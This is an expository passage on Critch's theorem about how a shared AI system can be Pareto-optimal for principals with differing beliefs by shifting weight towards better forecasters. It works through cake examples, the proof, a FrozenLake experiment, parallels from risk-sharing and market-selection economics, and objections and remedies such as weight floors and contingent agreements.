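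A robot that gave fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's utilities would never follow this policy. Let *r* be Alice's weight and 1 − *r* be Bob's. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, cutting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Alice if *r* is above 2/3, gives it all to Bob if *r* is below 1/3, and cuts it if *r* is in between.

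If Alice's weight is exactly 2/3, the robot is indifferent between cutting the cake and giving it all to Alice, so it could use the colour to choose between them. But Bob would never get more than half the cake, so he could not expect more than 20. If her weight is exactly 1/3, Alice would never get more than half, so she could not expect more than 20 either. So no fixed weights can give both of them 27.

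Weights that change with the colour can give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Suppose Alice and Bob start with half the weight each, and the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to the colour it sees. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 90% and 10% of the total. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, against 20 for cutting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. If the cake is green, the same calculation favours Bob. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11, or about 18% and 82%, leads to the same policy.

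### Each principal's decision problem

The theorem covers systems that act over many steps without seeing everything that matters. Each principal describes the system's task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. For principal *j*, this consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world, which the system may not see directly, and a probability Pⱼ(s₁) for each possible first state
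- the actions the system can take, and a probability Pⱼ(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
- the observations the system can make, and a probability Pⱼ(o | s) of observation *o* in state *s*
- a utility Uⱼ for every sequence of states
- the number of steps, *n*.

Every principal's problem has the same actions, observations and number of steps, so any policy can be applied to all of them. The problems can differ in other ways, even in which states are possible.

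At step *i*, the system has a history hᵢ, which contains its observations so far and its earlier actions. The policy π gives the probability of each action after each history. Principal *j*'s probability for a complete course of events is then

Pⱼ(s₁) × ∏ᵢ Pⱼ(oᵢ | sᵢ) × π(aᵢ | hᵢ) × Pⱼ(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

where the product runs over all the steps. The factor for the system's own actions is the same for every principal, because they all know the policy. They can therefore differ in how well they predict what the system will see, but not in how well they predict what it will do after seeing it.

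### The proof

The proof starts from the fact that the system can choose between policies at random before it begins. If it follows one policy with probability 30% and another with probability 70%, each principal's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two policies, weighted by those probabilities. If we plot every policy as a point, with one principal's expected utility on each axis, the points form a convex polygon, which is one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

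In the cake example, the upper-right edge of this polygon has corners at (30, 0), (29, 18), (27, 27), (18, 29) and (0, 30), with Alice's expected utility first. The second corner comes from giving Alice all of a red cake but half of a green one. Always cutting the cake gives (20, 20), which is inside the polygon, so some other policy is better for both.

Pareto-optimal policies lie on the upper-right edge. At any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the polygon without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives two weights, neither of them negative, for which the policy maximises

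w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

Here E₁ and E₂ are expectations under the first and second principals' beliefs, respectively. Conversely, any policy that maximises this sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, because a change that helped one principal without hurting the other would raise the sum.

If one party's weight is zero, whether a policy that maximises the sum is Pareto-optimal depends on the definition. Suppose Alice has all the weight and is certain that the cake will be red. Giving a green cake to her then adds nothing to the sum, and nor does giving it to Bob, who would like it. Under Critch's original definition, a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for everyone, and the theorem holds even with zero weights. Under the stricter definition that Critch and Russell use, a policy that gives Alice the green cake can maximise the sum without being Pareto-optimal, because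 giving it to Bob would be better for him and, by Alice's beliefs, no worse for her.

The two principals' problems can be combined into one by flipping a coin before the system starts, with probability w₁ of heads. If it lands heads, the world works as the first principal believes and the first principal's utilities count. If it lands tails, the second principal's beliefs and utilities apply. The system never sees the result. A policy's expected utility in this problem equals the weighted sum above, so the policies that maximise the sum are the ones a single decision-maker would choose for the combined problem.

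After each history, that decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected utility given everything observed so far. The observations are evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is proportional to

w₁ × P₁(o₁, …, oᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

which is the starting weight times the probability that the first principal gave to the observations, given the actions the system had taken. The same holds for tails and the second principal. The best action *a* after history hᵢ is therefore the one that maximises

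w₁ P₁(o₁, …, oᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) E₁[U₁ | hᵢ, a] + w₂ P₂(o₁, …, oᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) E₂[U₂ | hᵢ, a]

Apart from the complication about zero weights, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are starting weights for which it maximises this expression after every history. The condition is recursive because each expected utility depends on what the system will do later, so one must solve the last step first and work backwards. The condition extends to any number of principals, with one term in the expression for each.

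The system thus uses each principal's own beliefs, updated on the system's observations, to judge how good an action is for that principal. It also multiplies each principal's weight by the probability they assigned to those observations. The resulting shift in priority is called *bet-settling*.

If the principals have the same beliefs, the probabilities in the two terms are equal and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If they have the same utilities but different beliefs, the recursion reduces to pooling their beliefs linearly at the start and updating the pool by Bayes' rule. In the deployment vote, A and B share utilities that favour deployment when the chance of failure is below 4.8%. Their estimates of 2% and 10% average to 6%, so the system would not deploy at first. If it then runs harmless trials that both principals consider representative, each success multiplies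 A's weight relative to B's by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. After eight successes in a row, the pooled chance of failure is 4.7% and deployment becomes worthwhile. A single failure would divide A's relative weight by five, cancelling the effect of about 19 successes.

If Alice and Bob want the same thing, giving more weight to Alice's utilities changes nothing. If they differ in both beliefs and utilities, the better forecaster gains more influence over what the system tries to achieve. Critch finds this a little counterintuitive. The imaginary coin links questions of fact to questions of value, as if either the world worked as Alice thinks and her goals were right, or it worked as Bob thinks and his goals were right. Critch speculates that people who feel they have answered a moral question by observing the world may be doing something similar.

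The policy avoids Mongin's impossibility theorems, which assume that the group values an outcome equally in every state. The combined problem has a single belief and a single utility function, but the utility of an outcome depends on how the coin landed.

### A longer run of observations

Suppose that two principals will share a long series of cakes. The first thinks that each cake has a 60% chance of being red, and the second thinks the chance is 40%. They start with equal weights. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each green cake divides it by 1.5. After seven red cakes and three green ones, the ratio is

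1.5⁷ / 1.5³ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06

and the first principal has 5.06/6.06, or 0.835, of the weight. The order of the colours makes no difference.

If the principals value each cake as Alice and Bob do, a principal gets the whole of the next cake once they have more than two thirds of the weight. A lead of one red cake gives the first principal only 60%, but a lead of two gives 69%. So the robot cuts each cake unless one colour is ahead by at least two, in which case it gives the whole cake to the principal who expected that colour.

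Both principals like this policy. The first thinks there is a 36% chance that the first two cakes will both be red, a 48% chance of one of each colour, and a 16% chance that both will be green. From the second cake, the first principal therefore expects

0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 + 0.16 × 0 = 20.4

which is slightly better than half a cake. The second principal expects 20.4 too, with the colours reversed. By the hundredth cake, each expects about 29.4 out of a possible 30. If 60% is the true chance, the first principal is right to expect this, and the second will really get about 0.7 on average.

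Each principal also expects their own weight to rise on average. The first thinks there is a 60% chance that their weight will rise from 0.5 to 0.6 after one cake and a 40% chance that it will fall to 0.4, which averages 0.52. The second expects the same average for their own weight. People who are confident in a hypothesis expect new evidence to support it on average, so they are willing to bet some of their influence on it. Critch concludes that a policy is not Pareto-optimal if it could still shift priorities in a way that both sides would accept as a bet.

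If the true chance of a red cake is 60%, a typical run of 100 cakes has 60 red ones and 40 green ones, and the ratio of the weights is then 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The ratio varies widely between runs because each red cake in place of a green one multiplies it by 2.25. Nearly three quarters of runs have between 55 and 65 red cakes, which gives a ratio between about 58 and 190,000. The less accurate principal has the larger weight in about 17% of runs after ten cakes, but in fewer than 2% after 100.

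A principal can limit their loss by being less certain. Suppose the second principal gives a 10% chance to the first principal's hypothesis and a 90% chance to their own. The probability they give to any series of colours is then at least a tenth of the first principal's, so the ratio of the first principal's probability to theirs never exceeds ten to one. The second principal therefore always keeps at least 9% of the weight, however many cakes arrive.

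### The FrozenLake experiment

Desai and colleagues tested the theorem in FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards one of two kinds of goal. Principal 1 cares only about reaching goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 cares only about reaching goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. The agent can always see where it is. The researchers found its policy with an approximate planning method, using a sample of 331 possible beliefs about which principal's description of the world is true.

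In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2 in the top right corner. Principal 1 assigned each successful move a probability of 1 and Principal 2 assigned it 0.8, so each one multiplied Principal 1's weight relative to Principal 2's by 1.25. By frame 9, eight successful moves in a row had raised this relative weight about sixfold, and the agent turned downwards and went to goal 1 instead.

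In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had given this zero probability, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero immediately and the agent went to goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect as the agent acted, since someone who expects little from a shared system may be tempted to stop cooperating. From each point the agent reached, they simulated 100 continuations in the losing principal's version of the world and averaged the rewards. In the world without slipping, Principal 2 would have expected a high reward until frame 9 and much less after the agent turned. In the slippery world, Principal 1 would have expected little after the first move.

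The experiment consists of one run in each world, and the theorem already implies its main result. The experiment still shows that an approximate planner can reproduce the behaviour, and that a gradual shift in weight can have a sudden effect. Principal 2's weight fell a little with every successful move. But the agent could not go to both goals, so Principal 2's expected reward dropped sharply only when the agent changed course.

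### Sharing risks under different beliefs

Economists had already found the same pattern in how people share money. The study of efficient risk sharing goes back to Borch's *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (1962), which is about insurance companies that exchange risks with one another. Borch found that if each company takes the market price as given, they will not in general reach a Pareto-optimal result, so they have to negotiate.

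Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, sets out the condition for efficient sharing when people have different beliefs. In every state *s*, the product

λᵢ × pᵢ(s) × uᵢ′(cᵢ)

must be the same for each member *i* of the group. Here λᵢ is the member's weight, pᵢ(s) is their own probability for the state, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is their marginal utility, or how much they would value an extra dollar on top of the amount cᵢ that they receive in that state. If one member's product were higher than another's, moving a dollar to that member in that state would increase the weighted sum of expected utilities. The first two factors multiply a starting weight by a probability, exactly as the recursion does.

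The size of the shift in money depends on the members' utilities. If utility is the logarithm of money, marginal utility is 1/c and each member's share is proportional to λᵢ × pᵢ(s). If the two principals were sharing money instead of cakes, the first would get 83.5% of it after seven reds in ten draws. If they were more risk-averse, with marginal utility 1/c², the ratio of their shares would be the square root of 5.06, or 2.25, and the first would get 69%.

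Members' attitudes to risk also affect which probabilities the group should use when deciding how much total risk to take. Suppose all members but one think two states are equally likely, and the remaining member gives the second state a 1% higher probability than the first. If that member bears 30% of the group's risk, Gollier shows that the group should treat the second state as 0.3% more likely. Members who bear no risk have no influence on the group's probabilities.

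This affects the choice between linear and geometric pooling. According to Gollier, a weighted arithmetic average of the members' probabilities is efficient if and only if they all have logarithmic utility. A geometric average is efficient only if they all have the same utility function and their willingness to take a given risk does not depend on how rich they are. These results apply to people who can trade risks freely, but principals who share an AI system may have no easy way to compensate one another in each possible state of the world.

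In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, Wilson (1967) had already studied risk sharing over time, for a syndicate that pays its members dividends over a series of periods. In the special case Wilson solved, the syndicate acts like one person whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of the members by explicit formulas. Wilson developed a general theory of syndicates in 1968. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected its main result by showing that when beliefs differ, linear sharing contracts are sufficient for a syndicate to exist but not necessary.

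Critch's theorem is more general in that it lets the system take any available action, including those that change the world or determine what it observes, and does not require the principals to have anything they can divide. When principals can divide money, a small shift in weight moves a small amount of money, but the FrozenLake agent could only carry on or turn round.

### When markets favour accurate traders

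If influence goes to whoever predicts best, the other parties may eventually have almost none. Economists have studied this possibility in financial markets, where the *market selection hypothesis* holds that traders with accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, start with a *complete* market, where people can buy a claim to a dollar in any future state. The equilibrium of such a market is Pareto-optimal. In the main example, equally patient traders have logarithmic utility and divide their investments among the claims in proportion to their probabilities. The ratio of two traders' wealth then changes exactly as the weights do in Critch's theorem, and the price of each claim is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Blume and Easley describe this market as "a Bayesian learner". If one trader gives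 red a 60% chance, the other gives it 40%, and they start with equal wealth, a claim on red costs 50 cents. After seven reds in ten draws, it costs 56.7 cents.

The result does not depend on logarithmic utility. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that if traders are equally patient and choose how much to save, the market drives out those who make inaccurate predictions. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto-optimal way of dividing consumption in an economy of bounded size. Whether a trader survives in the long run depends only on their beliefs and patience, not on their attitude to risk.

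For repeated independent draws, one number for each trader sums this up:

survival index = log β − Σₛ ρ(s) log(ρ(s) / ρᵢ(s))

The discount factor β measures patience: it is the value today of a unit of utility one period from now. The sum measures how far the trader's probabilities ρᵢ are from the true probabilities ρ, and is zero if the two are equal. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market ends up consuming almost nothing.

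Patience can therefore make up for bad predictions. If the true chance of red is 60%, a trader who thinks it is 40% loses about 0.081 for inaccuracy. Suppose this trader has a discount factor of 0.98 and a perfectly accurate trader has one of 0.90. The inaccurate trader's advantage in log β is 0.085, which exceeds the loss, so the inaccurate trader eventually takes over. The same can happen with a shared AI system, because the principals' utilities cover the whole course of events. A principal who cares more about the distant future can keep control of late decisions despite a worse forecasting record.

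A trader can also fail by learning too slowly. Blume and Easley show that when two traders both eventually learn the truth, the market drives out the one who has to estimate more unknown quantities. The recursion depends on the whole record of predictions, so a principal does not regain lost weight just by coming to agree with a rival who was right earlier.

Selection can fail altogether if the market is incomplete. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders buy an asset that doubles in value each period. One knows this, and the other believes that it triples. The optimist therefore saves more. The accurate trader would like to bet against the optimist, but the market offers no claim that allows this. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half at the first date to less than 3% by the tenth. Critch's theorem makes a corresponding assumption that the policy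 can depend on the whole history of observations. A system with limited memory might be unable to settle some of its principals' bets.

Selection can also fail if the economy grows without limit, because the shape of people's utility functions then matters as well as their beliefs and patience. And if several traders share the highest survival index, none of them necessarily wins permanently. Suppose the true chance of red is 50%, so that beliefs of 60% and 40% are equally wrong. The ratio of the two traders' wealth swings back and forth forever, and each at times holds nearly everything. Blume and Easley (2006) prove in *The Market Organism* that, with four or more possible states and traders who differ in patience, a trader can share the highest index and still vanish if their beliefs lie between those of the others.

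Selecting the most accurate party may not produce the best forecast. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market that selects the most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging forecasts whose errors cancel out. Suppose the true chance of red is 52%, and one trader believes it is 60% while another believes it is 40%. The average of their beliefs is only two points off, but the first trader is slightly closer to the truth than the second and so ends up with nearly all the wealth. A Pareto-optimal policy would likewise shift weight to the first party's belief, even though the average is more accurate.

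*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) extends this research by comparing traders who update by Bayes' rule with *no-regret learners*. No-regret learners don't need a model of the world. They adjust their investments in response to results, aiming to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A Bayesian trader who considers finitely many models and gives the true one some probability drives no-regret learners out of the market. But if the true model is not among those considered, the Bayesian trader almost surely vanishes instead, even when one of the models is very close to the true one.

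Bayesian traders also adapt slowly when the world changes, because by then they may give the newly correct model almost no weight. Bet-settling has the same weakness. If the chance of red fell from 60% to 40% after the first 100 cakes, the principals' weights would typically take about another 100 cakes to become equal again. Easley and colleagues propose a modified update that keeps the weight on every model large enough to recover. A shared system could protect its principals' weights in a similar way, but it would generally no longer be Pareto-optimal by the beliefs they started with. Principals who foresee such changes can avoid the problem by including them in their own world models.

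### What the theorem assumes

At the start, the principals must have common knowledge of the policy and of one another's beliefs, and must still disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she has not, she should learn from his beliefs before betting against them. Critch suggests she might trade some of her weight for Bob's information, but leaves open how they would arrange this.

The theorem also doesn't specify the starting weights. A policy that serves one principal and ignores the other can be Pareto-optimal, but the other would be unlikely to accept it, since each principal has some fallback, such as building a separate system, and will want to do better than that. Even agreed weights may not determine a single policy. If Alice starts with exactly 9/11 of the weight, the policy that gives her and Bob 27 each and the one that gives her 29 and him 18 both maximise the weighted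 sum. Principals who want a particular division of the benefits may therefore need to specify more than their weights.

Someone also has to find out what the principals believe and want. Critch warns that they might exaggerate how good their fallback is, or misreport their beliefs to make the system's decisions seem to affect them more than they do. The theorem also assumes a clear boundary between the system and the world it acts on. This would not hold for an AI system that others can copy or simulate, because they could predict and exploit its decisions.

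Finally, the principals in the model choose a policy and then do nothing more. Critch and Russell note that real principals usually go on living in the environment where their system acts, and may still have some control over it. They would have to remain willing to uphold the agreement after its bets went against them.

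## Whether a shared AI system should settle its principals' bets

A Pareto-optimal policy has to shift priority towards the principal who predicts better, but principals can choose a policy that is not Pareto-optimal. In a December 2020 interview with Filan, Critch said that his theorem is not a recommendation and is partly a negative result, because he expects "a lot of bad outcomes" from the dynamics it describes. He defends bet-settling on the narrower ground that it makes people more likely to agree to share a system.

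### How betting could make agreement more likely

Nobody will sign an agreement unless they expect it to beat their fallback, which for a state might be building its own AI system. The drafter usually does not know exactly how good each fallback is. If the draft leaves some expected gain unused, that gain may be what a hesitant party needed in order to sign, and the talks may fail needlessly.

In the cake example, where Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green, each expects 20 if the robot always cuts the cake evenly and 27 if they bet on the colour. Suppose each fallback is equally likely to be worth anything from 15 to 30, independently of the other. The chance that both accept is then (5/15)², or about 11%, for the even cut and (12/15)², or 64%, for the bet.

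Critch and Russell fear that failure to agree on a shared system could start a race that leaves both sides less time to make their systems safe.

Critch also notes that parties are more likely to give up if the bargaining is complicated. This counts somewhat against bet-settling, because it requires the principals to establish what each of them believes as well as agree on weights.

The argument supports only as much betting as it takes to get everyone to sign. If both fallbacks are worth less than 20, an even split is enough. If each is worth 22, the robot could settle a bet on three cakes in every ten and split the other seven evenly. Alice and Bob would then each expect 22.1 per cake.

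### The cake policy and the no-betting test

Let *p* be the chance of a red cake. Alice does better from the bet than from the even cut only if 30*p* is above 20, so *p* must be above 2/3. Bob does better only if 30(1 − *p*) is above 20, so *p* must be below 1/3. No shared belief satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails the no-betting test.

The parties' total utility also favors the even cut. Under any shared belief, the bet is worth 30*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 in total, while the even cut is worth 40. The belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore ranks the even cut above the bet if Alice and Bob count equally. The ranking holds as long as Alice has between about 29% and 71% of the weight.

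Even if Alice's belief about the colour is right, the bet is wasteful, because it is worth 27 to her and only 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour, giving Alice the whole cake with 70% probability and cutting it with 30% probability. Alice would still expect 27, but Bob would expect 6. If they shared any belief about the colour short of certainty, some policy that ignores the colour would be at least as good for both and better for one.

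*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for people who trade claims on future events. If two traders assign different probabilities to those events, an allocation that gives something to both and is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs is not Pareto-optimal under any single true distribution. To be optimal by the traders' own beliefs, the allocation must make the ratio of their marginal utilities vary from event to event with the ratio of the probabilities they assign. To be optimal under a single distribution, it must keep the ratio of marginal utilities the same in every event at a given date. These conditions cannot both hold if the traders disagree.

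This does not show that banning the bet would benefit both. If red really is 90% likely, Alice loses 7 by switching to the even cut. The alternative that would benefit both depends on the true probability, which a mediator does not know either.

Whether the system should settle the bet also depends on what would happen without it. Suppose Alice and Bob will race to control the robot if they cannot agree. The winner gets every cake, but the race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If each is 90% sure of winning, each expects 0.8 × 0.9 × 30 = 21.6 from racing, so they will refuse the even cut and accept the bet.

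They cannot both be 90% likely to win. If they both put even odds on the race and on the colour, racing would be worth 12 to each of them and the bet would be worth 15. So the bet passes the no-betting test when the alternative is a race, which is itself a bet and a more destructive one, but fails when the alternative is an even cut.

This defence works only if the parties are overconfident about the race. If each party correctly valued its fallback at 22, no shared belief could justify the bet, because under any shared belief the bet is worth 15 or less to at least one of them.

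### Who loses, and what the losers can do

Critch told Filan that the result shows a trade-off between fairness and cooperation. Under terms that attract everyone in advance, whoever starts with more accurate beliefs does better. For example, he said, he had agreed to use a recording service for the interview because he assumed it was careful with people's data. If Filan had known that it was not, Critch's mistaken belief would have left him worse off, although without it he might not have agreed to take part. A shared AI system could disadvantage people with mistaken beliefs in this way at every step. Critch thinks the most likely misuse is that somebody simply runs the formula and people sign up because their mistaken beliefs make it look good to them.

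One reply is that the theorem assumes common knowledge of everyone's beliefs, so nobody should be betting against a rival they suspect knows more. But if people rarely have that common knowledge, as Critch thinks, the assumption does little to protect them in practice.

It offers even less to people whose representatives place the bets. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for restricting bets particularly compelling when institutions manage other people's money, and they would be troubled to see two retirement funds bet against each other. A government that bets its citizens' influence over an AI system is in much the same position.

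Filan pointed out that stock markets also reward the better informed, yet are stable and seem to work. Critch answered that some people have revolted against them, as in the Occupy Wall Street protests, and that a small group of good predictors could end up with most of the resources. Filan replied that an investor who knows little can buy the whole market through an index fund. A principal can protect itself in a similar way by giving some probability to its rival's forecast, since it then cannot lose all its weight. This is of little help to a principal that does not realise it knows less than its rival.

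A confident trader may lose for a long time without realising that their beliefs are wrong. Blume and colleagues simulate a trader who puts the chance of an event at 55% when it is really 50%. After 50 periods of average losses, the trader blames bad luck and still expects to prosper. In theory, this trader is certain they will eventually own everything, but their consumption tends towards zero.

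A defender can say that the loser gave up influence only in futures it considered unlikely. That is a fair answer for a short agreement, but over decades a principal may find a mistake in its own reasoning. Critch accepts that people change their beliefs by thinking, without new observations, and that his framework does not handle this well. A state that corrected its world model after ten years would not get back the weight it had lost under the old one.

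The loser may also quit or obstruct the system. Suppose whoever loses the bet on a cake can interfere with the robot, so both get only 10. The bet is then worth 10 to each of them, whatever the cake's colour, and both would rather have the even cut. Agreement is therefore less attractive when nobody can enforce the bets. The principals could make the system hard to interfere with, but the same protection would make it harder to correct if it malfunctioned.

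### Whether accuracy should earn influence

Another objection is that being right about facts does not make a person's values count for more. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Knowing best what should be done does not settle who should rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he makes this argument against the economist Bryan Caplan, who he thinks might want economists to have more votes because they know best.

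Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better ground for authority than "because there are more of us". Thomas Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement.

Caplan's reply gives little support to bet-settling. Experts might deserve more votes if their votes led to better decisions, but Alice's forecast does not help the robot divide a cake, because the colour decides only who gets to eat it. The system could use the more accurate forecast for its predictions without giving the forecaster's goals more weight.

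A better defence is that Alice's claim rests on a contract. Bob offered her the red cakes in return for the green ones, and she would have kept her side of the deal. Estlund observes that most people have never consented to their government's authority, so that authority needs some other basis. The principals of a shared system do consent, so his objection has little force between them, but it still applies to everyone who has to live with the system's decisions and never agreed to the contract.

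### The case for incomplete markets

Economists have asked whether limits on trade can protect people who would otherwise bet away their wealth. Blume and colleagues model two traders. In each period, one trader, chosen at random, has an income of 2/3 and the other has 1/3. Both therefore want insurance, but a market that sells full insurance also lets them bet on who will be richer. If one trader knows the odds are even and the other expects to be the poorer one 55% of the time, free trade leaves the mistaken trader as badly off as a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption would in a market where both know the odds.

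Blume and colleagues then compare three restrictions by how the worse-off trader fares in the worst case. They assume that the traders' beliefs and the true probability can each lie anywhere between 45% and 55%.

| Restriction | Effect on betting | Gain over free trade, as a permanent rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Traders can buy and sell only a riskless bond | Removes direct bets on income | 22.1% |
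| No trader can owe more than two years' income | Caps the total loss | 20.0% |
| Traders pay a tax on transactions | Slows the losses | About 14% |

The best borrowing limit in their example is 36% of a year's income, just above the 33% that traders with correct beliefs would borrow to insure themselves. Free trade does better than the bond market only when everyone's beliefs are close to the truth, for instance within one percentage point.

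These figures come from a simple model that judges a market by its worst case, which favours restrictions. Blume and colleagues consider the model's most important limitation that restrictions do not affect how much there is to share. Critch's argument is about such an effect, since a ban on bets could prevent the parties from building a shared system at all. The parallel is therefore closest for principals who would join even without the bets.

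### What the remedies cost

Sharing information before signing is the easiest remedy. Critch points out that a system should leave people's preferences alone, but that people can improve one another's beliefs. Alice and Bob would not have to agree for this to work. If sharing evidence brought them to 65% and 35% for red, each would expect only 19.5 from the bet, so both would prefer the even cut.

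But the better-informed party may not want to share evidence. If Alice has good evidence for her 90%, she expects 27 as long as Bob ignores it, but only 20 once he has seen it and they cut the cake. She would want more starting weight in return, and Bob would have to promise it before he knew what the evidence was worth. Filan also noted that people cannot easily pass on knowledge that rests on a lifetime of experience. Some disagreements will remain however much evidence people exchange.

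If so, the principals can limit the betting itself. The table gives averages per cake, and its third column is for someone who always gets the colour wrong.

| Policy | What each party expects | What a party gets if always wrong | Total under any shared belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on every cake | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| The same, with a floor below one third under each party's weight | 27 | 0 | 30 |
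| Bet on half the cakes and cut the rest | 23.5 | 10 | 35 |
| Never bet | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A floor on each party's weight changes how the robot divides a single cake only if the floor is high. After seeing a red cake, the robot gives all of it to Alice if she has more than two thirds of the weight. A floor of 20% would raise Bob's weight from 10% to 20%, and he would still get nothing. A floor above one third would make the robot split every cake, which would lower each party's expected utility by 7.

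Floors are more useful over a long series. In the example of the two principals who give each cake a 60% and a 40% chance of being red, the robot cuts the cake evenly unless one colour is ahead by at least two. Suppose the principals set a floor of about 23%, which is the trailing party's weight when the other colour is ahead by three, so that the robot ignores any lead beyond three. Two cakes in a row of the trailing colour are then always enough to restore the even cut. Without the floor, a party 20 cakes behind would need 19 more cakes of its own colour than of the other.

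Each party expects about 24.4 from a late cake with this floor, compared with 29.4 from the hundredth cake without it. If the true chance is 60%, the party that is wrong actually gets about 9.0 instead of 0.7. The floor works only because the robot discards part of the record. If the robot kept the full record and applied the floor only when dividing a cake, a floor of 23% would change nothing.

A shared system can also avoid permanent losses by staying able to serve everyone. Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2021) describes an agent that makes one tea and one coffee per turn, but can switch irreversibly to making two of the same drink. One principal wants only tea and the other only coffee. If their weights are even slightly unequal, the agent switches to the favored principal's drink, and the principals can no longer renegotiate over the other one. A lost bet could make equal weights unequal and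 lead to the same switch.

Turner proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to benefit each principal, in case the principals strike a new deal. He presents this as a first attempt, and it does not ensure that the principals can still redirect the agent. It also gives the winner of a bet no reason to reopen the deal.

If the robot refuses all bets, Alice and Bob each expect 7 less, a drop of about 26%. With the uncertain fallbacks described earlier, the chance of agreement also falls from 64% to 11%. The robot can still act on what it sees. If Alice could eat only red cake and Bob only green, giving red cakes to her and green ones to him would be better for both under any shared belief that allowed for both colours. This policy would pass the no-betting test because it responds to a difference in tastes.

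Bounded stakes are a compromise between refusing bets and settling all of them. When Alice and Bob each expect 21.6 from a race, the robot has to bet on more than 23% of the cakes before they will both sign. If a party that kept losing could get 10 per cake by quitting, betting on more than half of them would give it a reason to leave. Any share between these limits would get both parties to sign and keep the loser from leaving, but the lower end is better because every extra bet reduces the total under any belief they could share. Finding that end would require the parties to report their fallbacks honestly.

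## Contingent agreements that use differing beliefs

Principals who do not want a shared system to settle their bets at every step can instead agree in advance on what will follow from each of a few chosen events. This is a *contingent agreement*, one whose terms depend on how a specified uncertain event turns out. Negotiators use such agreements because people who expect different outcomes can all sign them.

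Howard Raiffa, who reported the first impossibility theorem for groups with differing beliefs, also wrote *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), which describes how parties can both gain when they assign different probabilities to events. Lax and Sebenius develop the idea in *3-D Negotiation* (2006). In their example, the owner of an electronics company expects it to grow quickly and a buyer is sceptical, so they cannot agree on a price. They can still agree on an *earn-out*, in which the buyer pays a fixed sum now and more later if the company does well.

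Suppose the company is worth $10 million to the owner if sales grow and $4 million if they don't, and $1 million more to the buyer in either case. The owner thinks growth is 80% likely, so the company is worth $8.8 million to him. The buyer thinks growth is 30% likely, so it is worth $6.8 million to her, and no fixed price suits both. But if the buyer pays $4.5 million now and $6 million more if sales grow, the owner expects to receive $9.3 million and the buyer expects to pay $6.3 million, so both accept. Each ends up $500,000 better off whether or not sales grow. The deal therefore passes the no-betting test, which requires that some shared belief would make the deal worthwhile for everyone involved.

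The same kind of contract can also be a pure bet. Suppose the company is worth no more to the buyer than to the owner, and they agree on $3 million now and another $8 million if sales grow. The owner expects to receive $9.4 million for a company worth $8.8 million, and the buyer expects to pay $5.4 million for one worth $5.8 million. Both want the deal, but it only moves $1 million from the buyer to the owner if sales grow, or $1 million from the owner to the buyer if they don't.

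### What an offer reveals, and whether negotiators think of it

A contingent term can expose a bluff. In an example from the Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, a builder promises to finish an extension in two months and the customer doubts it. The customer offers a 5% bonus for finishing on time and a 5% penalty for finishing late. If the fee is $100,000, a builder who is 90% sure of finishing on time expects to gain $4,000, while one who privately puts the chance at 30% expects to lose $2,000. A refusal therefore suggests that the builder doubts the promise.

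The customer should also learn from the builder's acceptance. Guhan Subramanian, quoted by the Program on Negotiation, warns that a sceptical homeowner may be misinformed and end up paying a bonus for nothing. Milgrom and Stokey make the same argument about bets. Lax and Sebenius see this inference as an advantage, because an owner who accepts an earn-out gives the buyer a reason to be more optimistic.

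An offer can also give the wrong impression. *Financial risk and the burdens of contracts* describes a company that needed an artist to spend a lot of time on designs and offered her a royalty on each set sold. The offer suggested that the company expected to sell few sets. The company and the artist settled on an attractive fixed fee.

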